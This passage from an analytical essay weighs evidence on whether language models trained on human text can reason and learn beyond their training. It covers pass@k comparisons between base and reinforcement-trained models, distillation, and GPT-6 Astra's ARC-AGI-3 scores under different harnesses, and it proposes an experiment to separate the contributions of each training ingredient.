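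Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In mathematics, they compared true base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained models scored higher at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

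A model with many attempts could produce a result like this by reaching the right numbers through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are further evidence against lucky guessing, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

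They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were about as likely as the base model's own more typical ones, which suggests that training had selected ways of reasoning the base model already had. This check used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

*Distillation*, in which a model trains on reasoning that a stronger model has written out, had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, but it also bears on the argument from text prediction, because distillation fits a model to text. The smaller model gained new abilities from text that showed the steps, as Malach's theorem would suggest. However, DeepSeek-R1 had learned some of its reasoning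 by reinforcement learning, so its text wasn't a record of human reasoning.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the base models had already learned to reason through problems that people thought required reinforcement learning, and mainly needed to do so more reliably. That would support the attainment premise. It would support sufficiency much less, because a system that solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and can't identify which attempt succeeded, is of little use to anyone without a checker.

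Their conclusion that the base model sets an upper bound is too strong. Given unlimited attempts, any model that gives every token some probability will write every possible solution, so all such models have the same ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. But then the bound depends on how many attempts count as practical.

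On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, it is able to do every step but completes the whole task only 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite of Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders the training problems, usually from easier to harder. To see why this could matter, suppose a problem requires two skills and a base model manages each 1% of the time. The model solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. Reinforcement learning on the whole problem would almost never produce a success to reward. If the model first practises each skill on easier problems and reaches 90% on both, it solves the whole problem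 81% of the time.

The models that Yue and colleagues tested were also small by current standards, and their training was short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model, and suggest that models may need better ways to explore and more interaction with an environment. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Its base model seems very unlikely to have found such a proof in a few hundred attempts, but only a test of the base model could show how much the later training added.

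### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence. They use tasks that are new to the system and need little prior knowledge, so a large corpus should help less. The first version consists of small coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Chollet, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), said scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, trained with reinforcement learning, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had also trained on the test's public examples.

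The second version restored the gap between people and models for a while. When it came out in March 2025, "pure LLMs" scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in the single digits, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, the foundation published its results for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation tested the model with two kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores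 at different settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore measure different things. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

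A harness can also contain human insight. *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness that ARC Prize built to contain as much human intelligence as possible. But ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as a way of managing memory, not as a source of hints about the games, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of learning than it would be if people had written the strategies.

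For Chollet's objection, the number of actions matters more than the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at this, so the result contradicted its prediction. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, noting its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

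These results strongly suggest that a trained model can do more than repeat skills from its training data. They don't fully meet Chollet's definition, which also counts a system's prior experience. Astra learned each game from very few moves, but only after training on vastly more text than any player has read. Whether to count that training against it depends on whether the question is how quickly Astra learns now or how efficiently it acquired that ability.

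ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The Live Science article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's records partly to heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI.

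### Separating the contributions

Even a perfect score on every such test would not show that a model can become generally intelligent by fitting human text, because frontier systems learn from more than text and often use tools. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. Astra wrote its own maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards, so its performance depended on both the model and its tools.

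The "Base LLMs" category on ARC Prize's leaderboard isn't limited to models trained only to predict text either. An older version of *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples, but both had training beyond next-token prediction. The current leaderboard uses the category only for the first two versions of the test.

A proper comparison would train several models of the same design and size, and change one ingredient at a time:

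| Model | Training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human text only | How far text prediction goes alone |
| B | A, then reinforcement learning on written problems | With A: what practice adds |
| C | Human text and images | With A: what images add |
| D | C, then reinforcement learning | With B: what images add once a model has practised |
| E | Reinforcement learning only, from a random start | With B: what text contributed |

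The researchers would test every model with and without tools and outside memory, on games unlike any in its training. They would also have to remove from the corpus any text written by other models. Otherwise model A could learn from the reasoning of systems trained with reinforcement learning, as the distilled student did.

We might not be able to attribute an improvement to text prediction or reinforcement learning alone. Suppose A solves 5% of the new games, B solves 60% and E solves none. Reinforcement learning would then have added 55 points to a model that had learned from text, but achieved nothing without the text. This result would support the view that text prediction supplies a starting point, and would count against the view that it is enough.

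To give model A a fair chance, the prompt should contain records of people learning other games from scratch, since a base model only continues documents. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison with the trained models even, and often got badly formatted or nonsensical replies. The researchers running the test should also report how often A succeeds in one attempt and in many, with the same limit on total moves for every model. If A won only after hundreds of restarts, it would be capable of winning, but it would not have learned the game as quickly as a person does.
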